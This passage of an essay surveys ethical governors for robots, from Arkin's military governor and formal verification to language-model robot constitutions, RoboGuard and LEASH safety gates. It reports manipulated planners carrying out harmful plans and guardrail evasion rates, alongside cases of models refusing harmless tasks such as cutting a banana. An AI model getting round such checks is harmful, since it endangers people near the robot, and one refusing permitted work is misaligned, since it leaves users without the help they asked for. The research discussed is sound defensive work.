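Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can prove that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". They use "reasons" to mean the rules and beliefs in the program, and these can be wrong.

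In the case of the failed brakes, suppose the planner fails to detect the member of staff on the right. It then labels the right turn only with damage to the aircraft, which makes it look better than turning left into the lights. The aircraft turns right and hits the person. The theorem still holds, because the agent did not know that the plan was unethical. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, include this limit in their claim that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

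A wrong ranking is just as dangerous, and the aircraft paper contains an example. Its program listing for the brake failure ranks the four harms in reverse, giving damage to the drone a 4 and hitting a crewed aircraft a 1. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But the paper defines higher numbers as worse, so a program with those numbers would continue straight into the crewed aircraft. A model checker could still prove that the program always chose the least unethical plan, because the ranking defines "least unethical". Nallur's worry about typing errors is therefore justified even for verified software, unless someone checks the ranking separately.

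The third weakness is the model of the world. The engines for the NAO robots predict that a human will stop when the helper comes within half a metre. Someone frightened of robots might instead walk faster towards the danger. The simulator would still count the interception as a rescue, and a proof about the decision rules would not reveal the mistake. Bremner and colleagues point to one partial remedy, a monitor that runs while the robot is in use and detects when an assumption behind the proof fails. Designers would still have to decide what the robot should do then, and stopping isn't always safe.

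### Newer work

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) tries to make the properties richer by applying fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to ethical decisions based on risk. Fuzzy logic suits harms that come in degrees, which ETHAN ignores. The paper also discusses an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match those of an ethicist. A robot would need both such a test, to check its ranking of harms, and a formal proof that its program follows the ranking.

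*Formal Raising* (2026) describes two more projects that use deontic logic. Priya and Rao combine it with statements about time, so a requirement can cover a system's behaviour over a period instead of a single decision. Ghosh and Smith sort an unmanned aircraft's actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden, and use model checking to analyse how the aircraft behaves as its surroundings change. *Formal Raising* proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, not only to the finished product.

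Other researchers combine rules with machine learning. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robots that handle objects. A learned component estimates an action's ethical risk, and a second component checks the action against explicit rules. The learned component could recognise dangers that nobody wrote down. But if it rates a dangerous movement as harmless, the second component applies its rules to false information, as with the undetected member of staff on the runway.

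The alternative to proving everything beforehand is to enforce the rules while the robot runs. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) does this with rules that cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. In tests in simulation and on a real humanoid robot, a separate enforcement program kept the robot to its rules and added negligible running time, compared with the three days that Bremner and colleagues needed for three options. But a program that checks only the present situation can't show in advance, as model checking can, that the rules will never conflict.

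### The same machinery for harmful ends

A consequence engine can be used for purposes other than ethics. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), Winfield's group has also used internal simulations to make robots safer and to let them imitate each other's goals. A robot that predicts which actions will help someone could use the same simulations to find actions that would hurt them.

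*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes a demonstration with two NAO robots in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot knew the answer and helped the other, the player, choose correctly. After a small change to how it valued outcomes, the same robot competed with the player or misled it. The researchers call this hardly surprising, since helping and harming require the same predictions.

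Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways a robot with an ethical governor could be made to behave unethically outside a laboratory. A manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits customers. No technical measure would prevent this, but the fear of exposure and published standards for robot ethics could discourage it. A user or technician might choose harmful settings, so Vanderelst and Winfield suggest setting a robot's ethics permanently at the factory. Hackers might change the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars, which they consider the most serious risk. Encrypting the rules and making each robot confirm them with a secure server would help, but neither would stop a determined attacker who had stolen the keys.

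Permanently setting a robot's ethics at the factory would also prevent it from correcting itself. The delivery robot that hit a woman beside a parked van could get a new speed rule only if its rules could be changed, and an attacker could try to change them the same way. Arkin's two-key rule is a possible compromise. A formal proof doesn't protect against such an attack, because it applies only to the program the researchers checked, not to whatever a hacker installs later.

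In an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) suggested disabling a robot that can't confirm its rules. In 2018 they suggested switching off only its ethical behaviour and letting it keep running. That may be reasonable for a robot that plays shell games, but on an armed drone it would remove the governor and leave the weapons working. An enemy might be able to cause this just by jamming the drone's connection to the server.

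The 2016 version's conclusion describes ethical robots as a pragmatic way to prevent some harms, and calls for laws to prevent misuse. The 2018 version's conclusion instead expresses serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

That conclusion seems too broad, because the danger depends on what the ethical component can do. If someone corrupts a governor that can only block actions, it becomes useless, but the robot is no worse than its controller alone. A corrupted consequence engine that can also propose actions could direct a harmless controller to hurt people. The same ability lets it pull someone back from a hole, so designers who want a robot to rescue people have to accept more of this risk than those who only want it to hold its fire.

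## Governors in care robots and in robots run by language models

Arkin's military governor and Winfield's consequence engine both deal with physical harm. A care robot can also fail people when no one is physically hurt, such as by doing nothing while a patient and a caregiver upset each other. Jaeeun Shim, an engineer at Georgia Tech, worked with Arkin to adapt the governor to this problem.

### A robot that watches a conversation

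Parkinson's disease gradually takes away people's control of their facial muscles. A patient who feels amused or hurt may look blank, which is called facial masking, and caregivers can easily misread them. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin propose a robot that joins patient and caregiver during therapy and steps in when either is at risk of losing dignity.

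The care robot's governor gets its data from microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat. As in the military version, software turns the data into true-or-false statements and checks them against rules. Each rule has the same fields as a constraint in the military governor, plus one that names a response. The military governor didn't need that field because it only had to decide whether the robot could fire.

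| Rule | What triggers it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for too long | Tries to calm the patient |
| No foul language | The patient uses too many foul words | Tries to calm the patient |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, except to say things like "uh-huh" | Tries to calm the patient |
| No withdrawing | The patient is silent for too long | Asks how the patient feels, or tells a joke |
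| Stay until the end | The seat is empty for too long | Asks the patient to come back |
| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a listed risk to the patient or the caregiver | Asks them to stop |

If several rules apply, the robot follows a fixed order of priority. Suppose a patient starts swearing while doing something that a doctor has listed as a risk. Safety comes first, so the robot says, "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." It speaks only one line at a time, but it can add a calming gesture if the two responses don't need the same moving parts. It also keeps a short history and doesn't repeat an intervention that has already failed.

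Doing nothing was always acceptable for the drone, whereas a care robot that stays silent lets a quarrel continue. But speaking up can make things worse, because telling an adult to calm down may embarrass them in front of their caregiver. The robot's rules for anger draw partly on a manual for treating substance abuse, which advises staff to tell angry patients what they may not do and what will happen if they continue. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules warned that the robot must not blame patients. The expert also wanted safety to come first and each patient's medical history to count for more. Shim and Arkin changed the design in response.

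A larger remaining problem is that five of the six rules apply only to the patient, although the robot is supposed to protect the caregiver's dignity too. A caregiver who mocked the patient or answered every question for them would break none of the rules. The rule about silence is also risky. Parkinson's often softens people's voices, so the robot could mistake this symptom for withdrawal and ask a patient who is already talking why they are so quiet.

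A second component partly covers the caregiver's side. It compares the patient's shame with the caregiver's empathy and makes the robot gesture when the empathy falls short. The researchers call it an ethical adaptor, though it doesn't restrict the robot as the military adaptor does. Like the caregiver, it has to recognise shame in someone whose face may not show it.

Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati later put the governor on a humanoid robot and recorded it intervening in staged conversations. They showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about whether the robot's responses were appropriate. The project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, reports that the interviews produced suggestions for improving the rules, but gives neither the number of participants nor their ratings. Interviews of this kind can reveal that a response sounds rude, but not whether the robot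 helps a real patient and caregiver get on better, since the participants only watched recordings.

### A patient who doesn't take the medicine

Nallur, who called the ethics of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot extremely fragile, has worked on a governor that care homes can adjust. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulate a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The dilemma arises when the resident postpones one reminder, then acknowledges the next but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, record the missed dose and wait until the next dose is due, or remind the resident again.

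The design borrows from virtue ethics, a tradition that judges actions by the character behind them and holds that people learn to act well by watching good examples. The governor combines four things:

1. **Rules.** The robot must follow the resident's instructions. If the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine, it must tell a care worker.
2. **Scores.** Each option gets a score for the resident's autonomy and another for their wellbeing.
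3. **Expert opinion.** An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience judged a set of example cases. The governor finds the three most similar to the present one and combines those judgements.
4. **Character.** Three settings control how much the robot values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts.

The robot normally follows its rules. It may bend a rule only if the expert's judgements support doing so and both the scores and the risk fit the robot's character.

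Recording the missed dose scores 0.5 on autonomy because it treats the decision as the resident's own, while alerting the care worker scores −0.7. Each further reminder lowers the score by 0.1. The wellbeing score depends on the medicine and on how many doses the resident has already missed. For a first missed dose, the paper's formula gives recording about −0.5 for a painkiller, −0.8 for blood pressure medicine and −0.95 for insulin. Alerting the care worker gets the same values but positive, so it scores higher when missing the dose is more dangerous.

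Ramanayake and Nallur ran the dilemma with four characters. In the table, "at once" means the first time the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.

| Character | Painkiller | Painkiller, two doses already missed | Blood pressure medicine | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then alerts | Alerts at once |
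| Values autonomy, accepts risk | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then alerts | Alerts at once |
| Moderate on all three settings | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then alerts | Alerts at once |
| Values wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds, then alerts | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

For the painkiller, the rule requires an alert, but the expert's cases support recording the dose after a few reminders. The second character accepts recording the dose. The first rejects recording as too risky and alerting as too intrusive, so it keeps reminding the resident. The fourth gives the resident one more chance and then calls the care worker.

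With the first character, the robot nags the resident. By the paper's scores, a seventh reminder would reduce the resident's autonomy as much as an alert would, without informing the care worker. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that this behaviour isn't ideal but call it predictable.

With insulin, all four characters behave the same because the expert agreed with the rule, and a character can't depart from a rule without the expert's support. This safeguard is valuable because a care home that is short of staff has a reason to choose the character that sends the fewest alerts, and the expert's cases limit how far that choice can endanger residents. However, it depends on one practitioner's opinions.

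Two ethicists rated each robot in six versions of the dilemma on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings average 4.1, and only one is below 3. But the ethicists had to take the robot's assigned character into account. One gave both autonomy-minded robots a 3 for alerting the care worker about blood pressure medicine after two missed doses, reasoning that robots with such characters should have overruled the expert. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted in character, not whether anyone should give a robot that character. Ramanayake and Nallur describe the simulation as deliberately simplified and not ready for real use.

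### Rules in plain English

All these governors depend on programmers to translate rules into code. When asked in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots, roboticists answered, "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues quote this reply in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and point out that language models have removed the obstacle.

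A robot run by a language model takes instructions in ordinary words. The model uses the instruction and camera images to produce a plan, such as "go to the kitchen, pick up the cup", and simpler software moves the wheels and arms. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a language model uses to check such plans. The model receives the constitution, an image, a description of the situation and the proposed instruction, and judges whether the instruction breaks a rule.

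In one example from Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The model identifies a fire-hazard rule that this would break and generates a proposal to turn off the stove first. Arkin's governor could also identify the rule that an attack would break, but the only safer ways it could suggest to reach the same goal were using a different weapon or position.

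The bigger difference is how the system recognises the facts. The 2009 governor had no term for funerals, so it could not protect soldiers burying a comrade in an open field. A language model could apply "do not attack people who are mourning" to that scene without anyone programming a test for mourning.

Nobody can be sure in advance how a language model will answer. In live demonstrations over video, a model correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion it refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It also refused to allow cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana refusal as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

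### Writing a constitution from pictures

Sermanet and colleagues used a language model to generate rules instead of writing them all themselves. They started with ordinary photographs taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. The language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the new picture. The language model then described several possible situations, listed good and bad instructions for each, and wrote a rule against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

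Another step merged the rules into a constitution, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with a rule already on the list. Some odd rules remained, including one that prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. That rule would confine most robots to one room but might suit a hospital.

The same process produced questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell desirable instructions from undesirable ones. Some questions use the generated pictures. Others come from reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments, such as a burn from a hot flat iron, or from ethical dilemmas and science fiction. The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for generating rules or training. The evaluation set has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 of those.

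The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, agreed with the human labels. In the "compromised" test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution if it had one.

| Constitution | Normal | Compromised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
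| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. In normal use, the constitution in that row scores only about four percentage points higher than no constitution, and less than three points higher than Asimov's laws. A constitution consisting only of the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal use, so the model had evidently already learned most of what the long constitutions contained.

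The constitutions made a much larger difference to the compromised model. A specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" leaves little room for a distorted idea of what is good to affect the model's judgment. The comparison with having no constitution is somewhat unfair, though, because a model without one had to say whether an instruction was desirable, while a model with one only had to say whether the instruction broke a rule.

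Even with the best constitution, the model got about one question in eight wrong in normal use. At that error rate, a household robot that checked 100 instructions a day would make about 12 mistakes. Most household instructions are probably easier than the benchmark's, but some mistakes would still be dangerous, and others would stop the robot from doing harmless tasks such as cutting bananas.

### Amending a constitution

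Sermanet and colleagues also let a language model revise the rules. The model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to handle it, and then looks for another. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a surgical robot that obeyed it strictly could not make an incision to save a patient's life. The amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead.

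This is similar to the after-action reflection that Arkin's group planned, except that the model starts from hypothetical failures it generates. It can make corrections before anyone gets hurt, but only for failures covered by those hypotheticals. Amendments can also take effect without passing a test against real cases.

As the table shows, amendment greatly improved the 32 generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. Those laws were already general and familiar, and the added exceptions may have made them less clear. Sermanet and colleagues found that amended rules tend to become wordy and similar to one another.

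The rules also became very long. Five rounds expanded the set of 32 from about 3,000 characters to 34,000. The set of 128 rules with the highest average score has nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review every constitution before use and have the final word, but few reviewers would notice a harmful exception in a text that long. A shorter set of 32 amended rules scored 82.3% in about 12,500 characters, which someone could read in a quarter of an hour. For a robot in a care home, rules that the staff can read seem worth a score two percentage points lower.

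Amendments also raise the problem that Arkin's two-key rule was meant to solve. Replacing "never injure" with "minimise harm" turns an absolute prohibition into a calculation, and a mistaken calculation could justify an injury. Someone should have to approve such a change, even if it raises the benchmark score.

### A separate checker

A constitution does little good if the model that wrote a harmful plan also checks it. Sermanet and colleagues therefore propose a "safety brain", an independent module that reviews the main model's commands before they reach the robot's body. Arkin put the governor in the same place. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands from a model that an attacker had manipulated. A second model with no constitution caught five of the seven. It caught all seven when it also had to reason step by step and was reminded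 that the scene was real.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built a fuller version called RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). A designer gives it a few general rules, which in the experiments were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The robot maintains a map of the places it can reach and the objects in each. RoboGuard then works in two stages.

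First, a language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step, and writes specific rules for that scene. Suppose the map shows exposed wiring in area 3. The model might write

G ¬goto(area 3)

where G means "always", so the robot must never go to area 3. This notation is temporal logic, which can also express rules about the order of events. The model joins all the specific rules into one formula:

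φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Second, an ordinary program checks the robot's plan against φ step by step. If the plan is "go to area 1, go to area 3, pick up the ladder", the program rejects it at the second step and substitutes a plan that obeys the rules. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the program's output satisfies φ for any input plan.

For Arkin's 2009 governor, people wrote exact rules before the mission, and software worked out the facts during it. RoboGuard needs only vague rules from people, which a language model turns into exact ones once it has the facts. The final check is as mechanical as Arkin's, but the proof covers only this check. If the model fails to write the rule about area 3, the robot may drive into the wiring without breaking any rule in φ.

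As another precaution, the model that writes the rules never receives the user's instructions, so instructions that lead the planner to propose something dangerous don't also influence the checker.

The tests focused on such manipulation and covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. The planner ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

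| Test | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, manipulated planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, attacker who can see RoboGuard's internal state | Not measured | 5.2% |
| Real wheeled robot, manipulated planner | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. These results are impressive, especially because the planner's own safety training was almost always effective against plain harmful requests but almost never against manipulation. However, the real robot was tested on only 35 harmful requests. If RoboGuard missed 8% of such requests on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 35.

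The remaining failures came from missing or wrong rules. In some scenes, the model had to account for a hammer being a possible weapon as well as a tool. Against one set of attacks, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of harmful plans that RoboGuard let through from 4.3% to 12.8%. When the researchers also made the model's answers more random, the share rose to 25.7%.

### What newer models do with a robot arm

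Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but they are still not reliably safe when controlling a robot. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, which adds video as well as limits that depend on the robot's body, such as how much it can lift. According to *ARC* (2026), the leading models of the time, including GPT-5, all broke at least 30% of the constraints when they had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

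Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, describes the model as the company's safest, with significant gains in following safety instructions and on a test about people nearby. A newsletter article, *gemini robotics er 2 explained*, reports that the model can stop a humanoid robot when someone approaches. The article also describes a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, of whether a model refuses to give the robot unsafe commands and asks a human when it should.

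Correct answers about safety don't guarantee safe behaviour, because each movement changes the situation. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore calls for tests in physical space. In one such test, *Inspect Robots* (2026), researchers gave six recent models control of a two-armed robot and four unsafe instructions, with 20 trials of each. On most tasks, no model refused in more than one trial in 20.

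*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a real robot arm. Some instructions were harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others became dangerous during the task, as when a cat jumped into the laundry basket as the robot was about to put a dumbbell in it. The models caused or risked harm at rates from 9% to 77%. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water.

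Zhu and colleagues then added three checks, or gates. The first reviews the task, the second reviews each proposed action, and the third reviews steps that the robot can't take back, such as pouring or opening the gripper. At each gate, a separate model looks at the current camera images and gives the proposal a safety score s between 0 and 1. The robot may go ahead only if

s > τ

where τ is a threshold set for that gate. If the second or third gate rejects something, the planner has to propose something else. Each approval covers only one task, action or step, so the planner never has standing permission to move the robot. In the same way, Arkin's drone could not fire unless a rule allowed that particular attack.

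An ordinary language model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks, which adds over three minutes to moving a cup. Zhu and colleagues therefore switched to "decision models", which are faster because they return a score instead of writing text. With the gates in place, harm fell for all six planners, and four of them caused none on the real robot. That result is encouraging, but with only 13 physical tasks, it is weak evidence about rare accidents.

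Some of the models also became so cautious around real people that they struggled to finish tasks, although they managed similar scenes in simulation. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured both how often a robot did harm and how often it completed its task safely. They report that the gates largely preserved performance.

### Flexible judgement and fixed checks

RoboGuard's results with more random answers illustrate a drawback of using a language model as a judge. The model may judge two nearly identical scenes differently, and its stated reason may not reveal why. The 2009 governor always gave the same answer to the same facts, and an engineer could trace a wrong answer to a particular rule. Formal verification could, in principle, cover all its decisions.

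Some designers therefore don't let the language model make the final decision. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot whose fixed checks measure the free space in four directions before it moves. The checks block or shorten any movement that would take it too far, and the planner "can neither skip nor persuade them". They work well for preventing collisions, because the robot can measure the space around it. They would not protect the phone, because the path to the bowl of water is clear.

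Translating the rules in advance is another option. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, turn written laboratory rules into conditions that a program can check while a robot works. They started with 203 rules and expanded them into 812 annotated examples for training and testing the translation. A laboratory could have a chemist check each translated rule before the robot starts, which isn't possible when a model writes new rules for every scene. But the robot again has no rule for anything the manual left out.

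*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to Arkin's original idea. A learned model predicts what the robot's next action will do, and legal rules in symbolic form block the action if the result would be illegal. People can add rules while the robot is running. This combines Arkin's explicit laws with the predictions of a consequence engine. However, if the learned model made an error, the rules would be applied to false facts.

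It seems sensible to use fixed checks for whatever a robot can measure and a language model for dangers that depend on meaning. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar design, with reasoning about the meaning of an action layered above low-level systems that avoid collisions. If either layer can stop the robot and neither can override the other's decision to stop, adding the language model can't weaken the fixed checks, though it can make the robot refuse too often.

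Several layers help less if they make the same mistakes. RoboGuard's planner and its rule-writing model both ran on GPT-4o. Hiding the user's instructions from the rule-writing model protects it from manipulation, but doesn't make up for information GPT-4o lacks. If GPT-4o lacks the information that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, the planner may include mixing them in its plan, and the checker will write no rule against it. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using different models for planning and checking. However, their planner and gates all use the same safety policy, so they are all more likely to miss a danger that the policy doesn't cover well.

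The checker also uses the same cameras as the system it checks. If the cup of milk hides the power strip from view, a good checker will approve the movement as readily as a poor one, so adding a camera would help more than adding another check.

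## Moral objections to governed robots, and the replies

Extra cameras and independent checkers would reduce a governor's mistakes, but some would remain. Arkin argues for governed robots in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* even though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly in battle, only better than soldiers do. If he is right, an army that refuses to use them will kill civilians whom robots would have spared. Anyone who objects on moral grounds must either show that he is wrong about the robots or explain why saving those lives doesn't justify using them.

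### Arkin's reasons and evidence

Arkin expects robots to do better than human soldiers, partly because a robot needn't protect itself and can wait to find out whether a man is armed before shooting. It also lacks the anger and fear that lead some soldiers to commit crimes. Arkin expects future robots to have better sensors than people, such as radar that works through walls, and to combine information from more sources before firing. In a mixed unit, a robot could report abuses by anyone on its own side, and he thinks its presence alone might make soldiers behave better.

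Another reason is scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers showed it climbing. A program that read the altitude directly would not have made that mistake.

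Arkin relies on the US Army Surgeon General's 2006 report on troops in Iraq for evidence about soldiers. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed in some cases, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. On other questions, the report gives separate figures for soldiers and marines.

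| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The finding about anger supports Arkin most directly. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

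### What the evidence leaves out

These figures show that soldiers often behave badly. Robots lack some of the causes, but they wouldn't necessarily behave better. A landmine feels no anger or fear, yet it kills whoever steps on it. A robot without any human failings can still have failings of its own, such as mistaking a farmer's hoe for a rifle.

The 10% figure also measures the wrong thing for this comparison. It is the share of troops who admitted to at least one act of mistreatment, whether a kick, a needlessly broken door or something worse. It doesn't measure how often soldiers attack civilians by mistake, which is the error a robot is most likely to make.

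Some of Arkin's evidence also supports the case against governed robots. He cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned the figure. He also cites a finding that half of the F-86 fighter pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns. Arkin uses these numbers to argue that people make poor fighters. But reluctance to kill, which a governed robot lacks, can also protect people whom the law doesn't, such as soldiers burying a comrade in an open field.

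Another problem with the argument from self-defence is that it applies equally to remotely piloted drones. A pilot in Nevada is in no danger from a man with a rifle in Afghanistan. Arkin replies that distance makes killing too easy, and that people have misused these drones. But an army could also put a governor on them and let it veto the pilot's attacks. The governor could stop an angry or careless pilot, and the pilot could still spare people whom the rules allow the drone to kill. To justify removing the pilot, Arkin would have to show that an autonomous robot does better than a pilot and governor together, which is harder than showing that it does better than a frightened infantryman.

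### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test would put soldiers and robots through the same situations under the same rules. It would count lawful targets they failed to attack as well as civilians they attacked, because a robot that never fired would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose one person in ten is a lawful target, and the results are as follows.

| | Lawful targets attacked | Civilians attacked |
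|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, 1,000 encounters | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| Robot, 1,000 encounters | 50 of 100 | 5 of 900 |
| Robot, 1,800 encounters | 90 of 180 | 9 of 1,620 |

After 1,000 encounters, the robot has attacked four fewer civilians than the soldiers did. But if the army needs to attack 90 lawful targets, it will keep sending the robot out until it reaches that number, and by then the robot will have attacked as many civilians as the soldiers did. The robot is safer only if the army accepts attacking fewer lawful targets.

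The test would also have to be large. If soldiers wrongly attacked 1% of the civilians they met and the robot 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 encounters with civilians for the soldiers and as many for the robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They could run that many in a simulator, but a soldier in a simulator hasn't just lost a friend, so the test would leave out much of the anger and fear that Arkin's argument depends on.

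DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme that could supply part of the comparison. ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is separate from Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name. Its stated aim is to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. A scale of difficulty would be useful because a robot might do better than soldiers on easy cases and much worse than them on hard ones. But the programme is meant to assess machines, so researchers would also have to put soldiers through the same cases to test Arkin's claim.

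Researchers would also have to decide whose deaths to count. According to *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Arkin's work exemplifies the view that killer robots are justified if using them leads to fewer deaths than using human fighters would. If robots saved 100 soldiers but killed ten more civilians, total deaths would fall by 90, but only because the army had shifted some of the danger from its soldiers to civilians. The article defends some uses of killer robots on different grounds and makes the fair distribution of risk the central question. Arkin could also reject trading civilians' lives for soldiers' lives, because his stated goal is to reduce harm to noncombatants.

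Umbrello and De Bellis go further than Arkin and conclude that autonomous weapons should replace humans in war, but only if the weapons are ethical, and at least until someone discovers a better way of fighting ethically. Under this condition, an army may not use a robot whose conduct nobody has compared with that of soldiers.

### Matthias on the governor

Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap", has criticised the governor itself. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he calls the comparison with a steam engine "dangerously misleading", partly because it hides a clash of interests. A mill owner wants a steady engine and so has every reason to keep Watt's governor working. An army wants to win, but moral rules sometimes protect its enemy. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he predicts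 that the military will give its machines a version of morality that favours its own side.

Armies do have some interest in restraint. Arkin mentions that the My Lai massacre in Vietnam damaged public opinion and the morale of American troops. But he also quotes a lawyer who defended a general's decision not to prosecute suspected war crimes and compared the laws of war to the Ten Commandments: "they're there, but no one pays attention to them". Armies have the least incentive to keep a governor strict when nobody is likely to find out that it has been loosened. A commander could loosen it by inflating the targets' military necessity scores, without changing the code.

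Matthias also accuses Arkin of confusing law, rules of engagement and morality. His example is the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin reproduces in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, but another, as Matthias reads it, makes any aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target, which would include airliners. He concludes that contradictory rules can't serve as binding instructions for a robot.

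Arkin's governor can handle this contradiction. Its prohibitions take priority over its obligations, so it would hold fire as long as it recognised the airliner. The broader complaint is harder to answer, because a governor could perfectly follow consistent rules that are still wrong. Matthias points out that military officials write rules of engagement in secret, and that the public can't check whether the code matches them. He wants independent people to build the moral software and the public to be able to read it.

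Publishing everything would help an enemy exploit the governor's limits. If an enemy knew that the governor blocked attacks within 100 metres of a cultural landmark, it could park its tanks 90 metres from a church. An army could instead publish the prohibitions and let outside inspectors examine the distances and thresholds in confidence. That wouldn't give Matthias the public control he wants, but it would be much better than leaving the army to inspect itself.

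Matthias's remaining objection is that a governor treats ethics as the correction of deviations from a reference action, and leaves out conscience and dissent. His description of correction fits Watt's governor better than Arkin's, but the point about dissent is more serious. When his interviewers raise the surveys of soldiers, he replies that every shop has some shoplifters, but nobody suggests that only machines should do the shopping. The comparison is poor because shoplifters don't kill anyone. He answers better by citing the people who refused orders under the Nazis and the soldiers who refused to fire on fellow citizens during the Arab Spring.

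Like soldiers, Arkin's robots can refuse orders, but only orders that break the rules in their memory. A dictator who wanted robots to fire on a crowd would write rules that allowed it, or leave out the governor. Soldiers can refuse an order even when every rule they have learned tells them to obey, but they often don't, so the comparison depends on the army. Robots with good rules might save lives in an army that already obeys the law, but elsewhere the same technology could replace the soldiers whose refusal was the last obstacle to a massacre.

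Matthias concedes that a robot might conceivably behave better in war than a person if independent people built it, its code were public and everyone agreed on the rules. He doesn't expect any of those conditions to hold in the real world.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, three philosophers, object to autonomous weapons even if they choose the right targets:

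1. A person who kills in war should do so for morally good reasons.
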